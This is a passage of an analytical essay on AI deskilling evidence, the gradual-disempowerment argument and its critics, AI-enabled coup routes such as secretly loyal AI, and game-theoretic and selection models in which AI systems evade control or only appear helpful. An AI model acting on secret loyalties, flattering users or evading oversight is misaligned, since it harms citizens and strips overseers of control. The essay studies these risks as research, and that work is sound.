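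The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction of an AI detection system, which the same doctors were then using for other patients. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and his colleague Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

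Critics have focused on the lack of random assignment to the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the main objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. However, 1,443 examinations are too few to rule out a moderate fall in rarer findings, which weakens the last objection.

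van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, accept the finding but interpret it differently. They distinguish automation bias, in which a doctor wrongly defers to the machine in a particular case, from a slow reallocation of skill, in which doctors practise less what a reliable tool does for them and concentrate on something else. The second is harmless unless the tool fails or misleads and nobody can manage without it. They suggest that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the system off. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

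Two further studies found no decline. In the Norwegian trial, doctors performed 5,013 examinations, each working first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and in 27.2% after it was removed. Three of the six got worse and three got better. The confidence interval includes both a fall to roughly 23% and a rise to roughly 31%, so a large loss is unlikely but a smaller one is possible.

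Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients, and suggest that any loss may be temporary. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), put the software in half of a centre's examination rooms for three years and analysed 4,712 patients. Their doctors also worked with and without AI over the same period, and their unaided detection did not fall. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 doctors and that the study was not randomised. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which would hide a loss. Still, if half the rooms have no AI, everyone keeps practising without it, more or less as van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

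On this evidence, experienced specialists don't reliably lose their skill within a few years. People who are still learning may be more vulnerable, though the results for them also vary. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but it compared only six people.

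The randomised evidence on learners comes mostly from short puzzles. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a dozen fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, and those who had worked alone solved 74%. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the researchers dropped anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant could help weak participants pass that test. A second experiment tested everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

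In the second experiment, most of the loss was among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that asking for hints prevents the loss. Their pay also didn't depend on getting the problems right, and some may have done worse because they were annoyed to lose the help.

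Other studies suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they have it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked a simulated assistant for help more often when asking cost less, and those who had asked did worse once the assistant was removed. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of their thinking to an assistant when they got feedback on how they were using it. A review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), found effects on unaided ability ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive. People who do the hard part themselves seem to do better, but none of the reviewed studies randomly assigned who did that part.

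### From individuals to institutions

Unlike a single participant in an experiment, an institution can have two people check the same case, compare how often each overrules the software, and hear from claimants who appeal. It can also make individual weaknesses worse by giving reviewers too many files, or by rewarding managers for adopting AI quickly, as the United Arab Emirates does. Experiments on individuals can't show whether institutions reduce or worsen these weaknesses overall.

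These experiments are also very short compared with the decades over which control might shift. Liu and colleagues' first experiment took about 13 minutes. The colonoscopy studies lasted from six months to three and a half years, but their software only marks spots on a screen, and the doctor does everything else. An agent that assesses a whole claim would leave an officer much less to practise on. Most of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used systems far weaker than today's. By the arithmetic of overruling, better systems should make case-by-case correction even harder.

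Green demands evidence that oversight works, and an agency could fairly easily collect at least one measure of this. It could add a few wrong proposals to each officer's queue, count how many the officers caught, and remove the rest before they affected any claimant. Repeating this every year would show whether officers who had spent a decade approving a machine's proposals could still recognize a wrong one.

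## Why institutions serve people, and what changes if they stop needing them

An agency will check whether its officers can still recognise a wrong proposal only if somebody wants to know. Ministers may want to know because they fear an election or a scandal, and judges may ask because claimants sue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that such pressures work largely because institutions need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, the paper argues, people could permanently lose control over the economy, culture and the state, even if AI improves gradually, no system tries to seize power and every system does the job its owner gave it.

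### The six claims

The argument goes as follows:

1. Governments, markets and other large systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
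4. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one makes the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

Institutions serve people mostly because of implicit influence, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People earn money by working, and firms make what those people buy, without anyone having to intend to steer the economy. If software did the work, consumers would no longer get this money through wages. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically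 valuable work, and finds that labour's share of GDP converges to zero. Wages in his model approach the value of the computing power that would do the same work, so they don't vanish, but the rest of the economy outgrows them.

Usefulness has often been poor protection, though. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved. The ability to withhold something protects people, and enslaved people could withhold very little. Governments also look after many people whose work they don't need. The council still pays towards the rent of the retired tenant on Housing Benefit, for example. A defender of the argument could reply that she lives in a country that needs other people, who vote, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves. If so, her protection should survive the automation of some jobs, but nobody knows whether it would survive the automation of nearly all of them.

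The claim that institutions serve people fairly well today is also open to dispute. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the whole framework depends on this claim, because people can correct an institution only if it already responds to them. Robodebt ran for more than four years even though Australia needed its workers. This doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that poor people start with much less influence to lose than the word "humanity" implies.

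The argument also depends on what AI becomes able to do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI progress stalled while firms still needed people for a good part of their work, wages and strikes would still give people much of the influence they have now. So far, the evidence of rapid progress is much stronger for computer work than for nursing or policing.

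The claim about existing bad incentives is the least speculative. The Department for Work and Pensions' measure for Housing Benefit already gives councils some reason to overlook tenants who are owed more benefit. Limited time, and perhaps scruples, keep council officers from fully acting on this incentive, but neither would restrain software set to maximise the same measure.

### Taxes, soldiers and laws

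Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over the state through changes in its revenue, security forces and laws. A government funded by taxes on people's work gains when they are healthy and well educated. Suppose it collects £100 billion a year, half of it from work, and a cut to schools eventually makes workers 10% less productive. The government loses about £5 billion a year. If AI companies paid £98 billion of the total and workers £2 billion, the same cut would cost it only about £200 million. Voters might be equally angry in both cases, but in the second the government would have less financial reason to reverse the cut.

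Governments also need people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons would carry out orders unless somebody had designed them not to. They might also let a government find and stop a protest before it grew.

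Laws restrain governments partly because people write, interpret and apply them. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Legislation could become so complex that citizens couldn't use it without AI, and reviewing the AI's work might require more AI. Parliament would then keep its formal authority but have little real control over the law.

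Together, these changes reduce people's implicit influence, which also weakens their explicit influence through voting. An election result has force partly because a government that ignored it would face strikes, unpaid taxes, disobedient officials and perhaps mutinous soldiers. A government that no longer faced these risks could keep holding elections but pay less attention to the results.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, described a harsher version in an interview with Rob Wiblin published in January 2026. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and lived on a government income, they would have time to protest and a strong reason to, since a bigger payment would be their main way of getting ahead. Duvenaud expects governments to restrict protest in response, because they would no longer need people to move about freely and get to work. Wiblin saw a tension in this, since citizens would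 lose their power by being too effective as activists. Citizens could be effective activists and still lose their power, but a government facing millions of them might also give in.

### How one loss leads to another

The economy, culture and the state can correct each other, as when states regulate companies or public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can also carry harmful influence. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both legislation and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and use the extra profit to lobby again.

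Restoring people's influence in one area can also weaken it in another. Suppose people lose their wages and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy things again, so they regain some influence over the economy, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them. They might then let the state decide what AI may publish, to protect themselves from AI-made propaganda, and this would give the state power over what they think of it.

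The order in which this happens is uncertain. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. It cites as evidence that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but that claim is too strong. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that switching Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election did not measurably change how polarised they were. The experiment can't rule out a slower effect on a whole society, but it hardly supports the claim that a spiral is already under way.

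*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will probably compete with colleagues who use AI before they compete with independent AI. If those colleagues' output reflects human values less well but costs much less, it may still outcompete other workers' output. Economically important work would then reflect human values less well even while people are still doing it.

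In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raises a good objection to the idea of a spiral. If the three systems reinforce each other and start out serving people reasonably well, he asks, why wouldn't that reinforcement keep them serving people? Feedback can amplify a change in either direction, so something else has to push all three systems the same way. In the argument for a spiral, that is the falling need for people. The claim that losses spread therefore implies that a loss would be faster and broader, but it gives no independent reason to expect one.

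### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose most of their influence and still get richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Some simple arithmetic connects the two. If $Y$ is the size of the economy, $s$ is the share of income that goes to people, and $p$ is the price of what they need to live, then the amount they can afford is proportional to

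$$\frac{sY}{p}.$$

If the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 1%, their income still rises tenfold. If land, energy and food then cost five times as much, people can afford twice as much of them as before, despite directing only 1% of the economy's spending. If those prices instead rise fiftyfold, people can afford only a fifth as much. Their income grows equally in both cases, so whether they end up better off depends on how hard AI-run businesses bid for the same land and energy.

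Duvenaud expects a long and fairly comfortable period before that competition begins. He told Wiblin that people might live in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling, until a basic resource becomes scarce. Keeping a few people on an acre of land could then look "criminally decadent" if the same energy could run millions of virtual beings. He concedes that this is one of the vaguer parts of his account, and that people may keep a small income forever because supporting them would be cheap.

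Relative disempowerment would be hard for the people living through it to notice. Crime might fall and public services improve while voters gradually lost their influence over both. Such disempowerment need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A rich population that had lost its influence but could still organise, train its own experts and replace its government would not be permanently disempowered.

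### States that live on oil

No society has run without human labour, so Kulveit and colleagues turn to rentier states, which get much of their revenue from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Their rulers don't have to tax people heavily and can use the oil money to keep important groups loyal. They argue that if AI profits replaced taxes on work, other governments would start to resemble these states.

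Political scientists have disputed for 25 years whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that heavier oil exporters were less democratic, after allowing for income and several other differences. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. The effect wasn't limited to the Middle East. He found some support for the tax explanation and for the simpler explanation that oil revenue pays for police and soldiers.

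Comparing countries with one another can mislead, because Kuwait, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, using data on up to 168 of them from 1800 to 2006. They tested whether a country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. On the whole it didn't, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with slightly more democracy.

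In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They accepted that there might have been no harmful effect before the 1970s, but found a pronounced one from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments seized control of their oil industries in the 1970s. If so, two centuries of data would hide an effect that existed only in the last three decades. This seems to me the most convincing reading of the dispute, because it fits both sets of results and the proposed mechanism.

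If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the money from AI. A country that hosts the leading AI companies could tax them and come to resemble a post-1980 oil state. Most countries host none, so their governments might lose revenue from taxes on work without gaining much to replace it.

The analogy supports a narrower conclusion than some writers draw from it. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the units of text AI systems process, claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens have had subsidies, free health care and many government jobs, but little say in how their rulers govern. Their position looks more like relative disempowerment. A government that relied on the proposed tax would also have the kind of revenue that is supposed to make rulers ignore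 their citizens.

Andersen and Ross's result is also about autocracies that fail to become democratic, and it gives much less reason to expect an established democracy to collapse. Norway began pumping oil in 1971, when its democratic institutions were already old, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. However, the comparison with oil states understates the risk from AGI in one respect. Oil states still need people to work in their hospitals, police their streets and run their ministries, even if many of the workers are foreigners, whereas AGI would remove that need as well.

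### Would owners and rulers lose control too?

Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose a great deal in this way, but he doubts that everyone would. His notes, which he calls very rough, mostly concern a world where people have solved alignment.

His economic objection is that people will stop earning wages, but some of them will still own the factories, data centres and shares. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to those owners. If AI does earn wages, competition may hold them down to the cost of the computing power it runs on, because anyone can make another copy, leaving AI with nothing to save. If it earned more than that, governments could tax its income at over 50% and give the money to people.

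Kulveit replied that each of these protections increases reliance on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant, writing on Kulveit's behalf, said that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good reply because it explains why the same legal right becomes more fragile once people have nothing to fall back on. The same participant noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. That example is now dated, since both companies were preparing to sell shares by the summer of 2026. It also always suggested that wealth would go to an elite more than to machines.

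The argument about AI wages is less settled. Competition also holds down companies' profits, yet some companies earn more than their costs and grow for decades. Some AI systems, or firms that AI runs, might do the same. Davidson thinks AI earnings would stay close enough to costs for people to keep most of the spendable money.

He also expects people with money to keep control of culture, because they choose what to watch and read. Kulveit objected that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. He observed that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson countered that people would own the AI producing the culture, and that ideas that really harmed their believers would also make them less influential. But a company that owns such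 an AI can direct it to produce whatever gets the most clicks, as people already do, even if nobody wants the resulting culture.

The most important disagreement is over whether leaders could lose control. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could all lose it. If alignment is solved, they could ask a truthful AI what their policies would lead to, and it would warn them. They are also few enough to negotiate, and AI could help them reach a deal.

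Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large organisations, because the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than directs it. He expects an institution's AI to follow the institution's interests instead of its leader's. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the thirteenth century the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but the present king has practically no say. Duvenaud uses the same example and also cites the English landowners who held most of the wealth and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but missed most of the new wealth it created.

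One commenter objected that kings lost power because others forced them to give it up, not through a quiet drift. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, James II lost his throne in 1688, and the execution of Louis XVI gave later kings a good reason to compromise. On this reading, the history of monarchy resembles a violent AI takeover, the scenario *Gradual Disempowerment* was meant to differ from. That history does show that a formal right can outlast real power by centuries, but it is weak evidence that a ruler will lose power when nobody is trying to take it.

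One suggestion is that leaders might give up control knowingly. A leader could accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and an AI takes over afterwards. Rivals, including those who care about what happens later, would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. This could happen without bad advice, but it requires competition so strong that a few dozen people can't agree to limit it. How strong it would have to be is a question for formal models.

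Truthful advice might also be scarce. When Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, he imagined customers who prefer AI that flatters them, companies that sell it, and governments that want AI to justify their rivalry. Eventually the companies' own staff might believe what it says. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because businesses need truthful AI for anything they can check, and that honesty may carry over to what they can't.

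Davidson's last main objection is that much of the work can wait. He argues that a coup may be over before anyone can respond, but a gradual loss of power gives people years to study the problem and powerful AI to help them solve it. However, OpenAI's pauses came much faster than the end of Robodebt, which suggests that the speed of a response depends on how much power the victims have. If people are gradually losing power, a later response may be better informed but harder to carry out, so postponing all the work looks unwise.

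Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He had spent a couple of days on the question and didn't use a model to derive the ratio. Duvenaud seems far more pessimistic, giving a 70% to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, but his estimate also covers cases in which people haven't solved alignment.

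Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what that phrase means. Kulveit uses alignment to mean roughly that AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even with AI that is aligned in this sense. Davidson replied that this degree of alignment would still leave him far less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so their disagreement isn't only about the definition. A co-author was mainly concerned that an alignment method might exist but make AI so much less capable that competitors don't use it. Davidson would presumably count that as misalignment.

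In February 2026 Kulveit extended his criticism to economists. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues that most economic models of a world with AGI are irrelevant or misleading because they change a few parameters and leave the structure of society as it is. This criticism is also relevant to Davidson's case, in which owners keep their property under roughly today's laws. But if the structure of society is that unpredictable, it is also harder to be confident that people will lose.

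### Control by a few

The rival outcome is that a small group keeps control and everyone else loses it. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named after the "resource curse" of oil states, explains how this could happen without anyone planning it. Companies and governments invest in people because people produce wealth. Once AI produces it more cheaply, whoever owns the AI has less reason to fund schools, pay wages or protect political rights. Drago and Laine expect companies to first stop hiring junior staff and then automate increasingly senior jobs. In an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine argued that such AI would also make existing powers more effective, more entrenched and harder to displace.

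Drago and Laine's scenario begins like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but owners and officials stay in charge of the machines. They want to prevent this by making AI safer without giving a few people control of it, spreading AI that makes people more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their economic leverage.

A small group might also take power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, as the Moscow plotters discovered. They describe three ways in which AI could replace that help:

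- A head of state or company could openly deploy AI that obeys him personally, in the army or the civil service for example.
- Someone involved in building an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which would persist when other organisations, including the armed forces, adopted it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or manipulate opponents.

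A president or a company boss could use any of these. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Davidson, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over 30 years. This is also a judgment, and past coups can't confirm it because they all needed human accomplices.

Whether a few people or nobody ends up in control depends on whether less need for human work weakens the explicit control of owners and rulers as well as that of citizens. If a president's orders and a shareholder's property still determine what AI does after human work has lost its value, the result is power concentration. If those rights become as ceremonial as the king's claim to customs duties, nobody keeps control. Oil states suggest the first outcome, since their rulers have usually kept firm control of the money. But those rulers give orders to people, whose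 work they can understand and whom they can replace. It is untested whether a ruler would keep control if the whole administration were software.

The answer may depend on whom that software obeys. Kulveit argues that if the US government's AI served the state in general, no person would have much real power and officials would merely approve its proposals. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Preventing both outcomes is difficult. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI to refuse to help with coups, and they want government systems to follow the law instead of one leader's wishes, but an AI that answers to an institution rather than to any particular person is what Kulveit fears. One solution would be to let elected people change the system's goals while preventing any of them from doing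 it alone, which works only if they understand what they are changing.

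## Models of how delegation spreads and becomes hard to undo

Leaders who understand exactly what they are giving up may still delegate if their rivals do. The strength of this competitive pressure depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how much a firm saves by checking its software less. Formal models can show what would follow from particular values of these quantities and which assumptions a prediction depends on, but the values themselves have to come from measurement.

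### A game about costly oversight

Suppose two insurers, A and B, use software to settle claims, and each decides whether to keep paying people to check the software. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops oversight | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps oversight, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops it, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. Dropping oversight therefore gains A one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it.

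A penalty $f$ for dropping oversight changes the outcome if $4-f<3$ and $2-f<1$, which both hold when $f$ is greater than 1. Each insurer then does better by keeping oversight, whatever the other does. If the regulator catches only one offender in five, the penalty has to be greater than 5, which is more than either insurer can earn in this game. Offenders are also hard to catch, because a firm can keep every sign-off in place but give its staff less time for each case.

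The two insurers could also keep oversight without a regulator if they expect to go on competing and can see what the other does. Each could keep oversight until the other drops it, and then drop it for good. An insurer that drops it first gains one point immediately but loses one point in every later round, so it does worse on average if the chance of another round is always above one half. This arrangement is harder to maintain with fifty insurers, or if nobody can see how carefully a rival checks its claims.

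The table leaves out accidents. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) includes them in a game where two companies race to develop AI. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The unsafe choice is better in any single round, but a company that makes it too often may lose all its winnings at the end. This risk can make safety worthwhile for a selfish company if the company itself bears the loss. With Robodebt, by contrast, the people who received the bills bore most of the cost of its errors for years.

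OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows how an accident can change the payoffs. In the simple game, neither company should slow down alone, but the break-in at Hugging Face made continuing as before worse for OpenAI than it had been.

The game also assumes that oversight is worth having. If people who check a very accurate system mostly overturn correct decisions, dropping the checks may be good for everyone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a model in which delegating to artificial agents distributes influence more equally and satisfies minorities more often. Delegation could therefore spread because it works well, and its spread alone doesn't show that anyone is in a trap.

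### Selection among organisations

A whole sector can move towards light oversight even if no organisation ever changes its own practice, because lightly supervised organisations may grow faster. If their share of the sector is $x_0$ at the start and they grow by a fraction $s$ a year relative to the rest, then after $t$ years

$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}=\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}(1+s)^t.$$

Suppose organizations that delegate start with 10% of the sector, a ratio of one to nine with the rest. If their annual growth advantage is $s$, they reach half the sector after $t$ years, where $(1+s)^t=9$. This takes about 45 years with a 5% advantage and about 12 years with a 20% advantage. Going from half to 90% takes just as long again.

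The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, that organisations don't copy each other and that nobody changes the law. Above all, it assumes that light oversight remains an advantage after its failures are counted. If failures put 2% of the lightly supervised organisations out of business every year, the 5% advantage shrinks to 2.9%, and their share takes about 77 years to reach half. If failures close more than 4.8% of them a year, their share falls. A fairly small change in the failure rate can reverse the prediction, and the failure rate of organisations run largely by AI agents is unknown.

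The advantage might also grow as more organisations automate. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who expect fully automated companies to prefer dealing with one another because they can complete trades faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that once AI sets the pace of business, a company needs more AI just to keep up. High-speed share trading already works this way, but many markets don't reward deciding a second earlier.

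The calculation applies much less well to governments. A council that assesses Housing Benefit slowly doesn't lose its tenants to a faster council. Its managers may copy other councils, or ministers may reward them for automating, but these are choices that voters or courts can influence. Competition between states is stronger in defence and in attracting industry than in paying benefits.

### Selection among AI systems

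Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea of selection to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His 2024 slides of the same title give the argument in three steps: natural selection produces selfish behaviour, it may become a dominant force in AI development, and future AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish, which will erode human control. "Selfish" here describes a system's effects and doesn't require any motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that are harder to interpret, since this reduces human control.

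In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that people choose which AI systems to copy. They compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select animals for obedience and against aggression. Customers may likewise prefer obedient, unaggressive AI, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich would accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if AI systems started to reproduce by themselves and compete without human direction.

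The disagreement is therefore largely about how close that condition is. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction in a 2026 paper (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). In their "breeder" scenarios people set the criteria and control reproduction, and in their "ecosystem" scenarios selection comes from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think AI that evolves in this way may soon emerge and want people to keep complete control over its reproduction. Boudry has since published a commentary against their paper, as he recounts in *What Does AI Want?* Most of the selection is still deliberate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that training is the main selection pressure on the most powerful systems, and that dissatisfied users and developers replacing their systems could matter more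 later.

Domestication only helps if the breeder selects for the right trait. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI agents answer the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents.

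Over ten runs of each market, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors were expensive and fell from 37% to 10% where only tokens were expensive. The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback, so they couldn't have planned these changes. Instructions that led to short answers survived because agents paid for every token, and agents that wrote less also calculated less well. Without selection, accuracy drifted up to 67%, though this could be due to chance.

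The result gives some support to both sides. People set the prices, and the agents became accurate when the price was right. But the agents in the other market gave wrong answers even though nobody wanted them. The result is a less reliable guide to real markets because customers in these markets could not refuse to pay for a wrong answer. Real customers usually can, although a benefit claimant can't choose another benefits office.

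*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when selection would favour AI that helps people, even if helping somewhat reduces its own spread. It argues that helping can work as insurance. Copies of the same AI share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them. If people then restore the copies that have helped them, a family of AI systems does better over time when some of its copies are helpful.

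Suppose the selfish copies of an AI double in number in a normal year, while the helpful ones increase by 50%. Every fifth year, a failure wipes out all the selfish copies, and people restore all the helpful ones. An entirely selfish family of copies dies out within five years. A family in which every copy helps grows by a factor of $1.5^4\approx5.1$ over those five years. One in which each copy has an 80% chance of being helpful grows by $1.6^4\times0.8\approx5.2$, the highest possible factor. But if the AI can restore half of its selfish copies without human help, a purely selfish family grows by $2^4\times0.5=8$, and including helpful copies no longer increases growth.

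Lo and Zhao find the same general pattern in their model, where selection favours helpfulness only if people can tell fairly accurately which systems have helped them and the systems still need people. Systems may stop needing people if they learn to repair themselves, or if there are so many copies that human help makes little difference to each. People may also fail to identify which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort while everyone shares the benefit. This gives people a reason to leave the checking to others, much as the two insurers do.

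They also find that when checks are imperfect, a weak penalty doesn't stop selfish behaviour, but a very strong one can favour systems that only look helpful or that evade control. A regulator in the oversight game could face the same problem if a large fine made faking oversight more profitable than providing it. These results come from equations and simulations, not from observed AI populations, and they don't show when AI might become able to maintain itself. They are consistent with the earlier point that being needed protects people only if they can withhold their help.

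### Increasing returns and the cost of going back

An arrangement can spread widely without becoming hard to reverse. The standard account of how wide adoption can make it hard to reverse is W. Brian Arthur's economic model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, each technology improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Railways are a simple example. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the lines it connects to use the same gauge.

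Suppose councils are choosing between two benefits systems, A and B. Half of the councils value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half value A at 7 and B at 10. A system's value to every council rises by 1 for each council already using it, perhaps because there are more trained staff to hire. Councils choose one at a time in random order, and the first eight happen to prefer A, B, A, A, B, A, A and A. Each picks its favourite, so A has six users and B has two. The ninth council prefers B, but B is now worth $10+2=12$ to it and A is worth $7+6=13$. It picks A, and so does every council after it.

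Nothing about A made its win likely, and B could have won if the councils had arrived in a different order. In this example, a system wins the whole market once it leads by four councils, which takes 16 choices on average. Reversing the result becomes more expensive with each further adoption. When A leads by four, a council that prefers B would need a subsidy of just over 1 to choose B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 97. Arthur concludes more generally that the winner need not be the most efficient technology, that nobody can predict it from ordinary supply and demand, and that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge it.

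The outcome depends on how long the benefits of popularity keep growing. If they never added more than 2 to a system's value, every council would keep choosing its favourite and both systems would survive. Increasing returns therefore lead to lock-in only if they outweigh the differences in what people want.

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed example. IIASA, the institute that published Arthur's early work on the subject, describes the layout as inefficient but dominant. The economic historian Paul David popularized the example in 1985, arguing that typists learned QWERTY because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. The best-known test in Dvorak's favour was a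 poorly controlled US Navy study from the 1940s, and a government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak.

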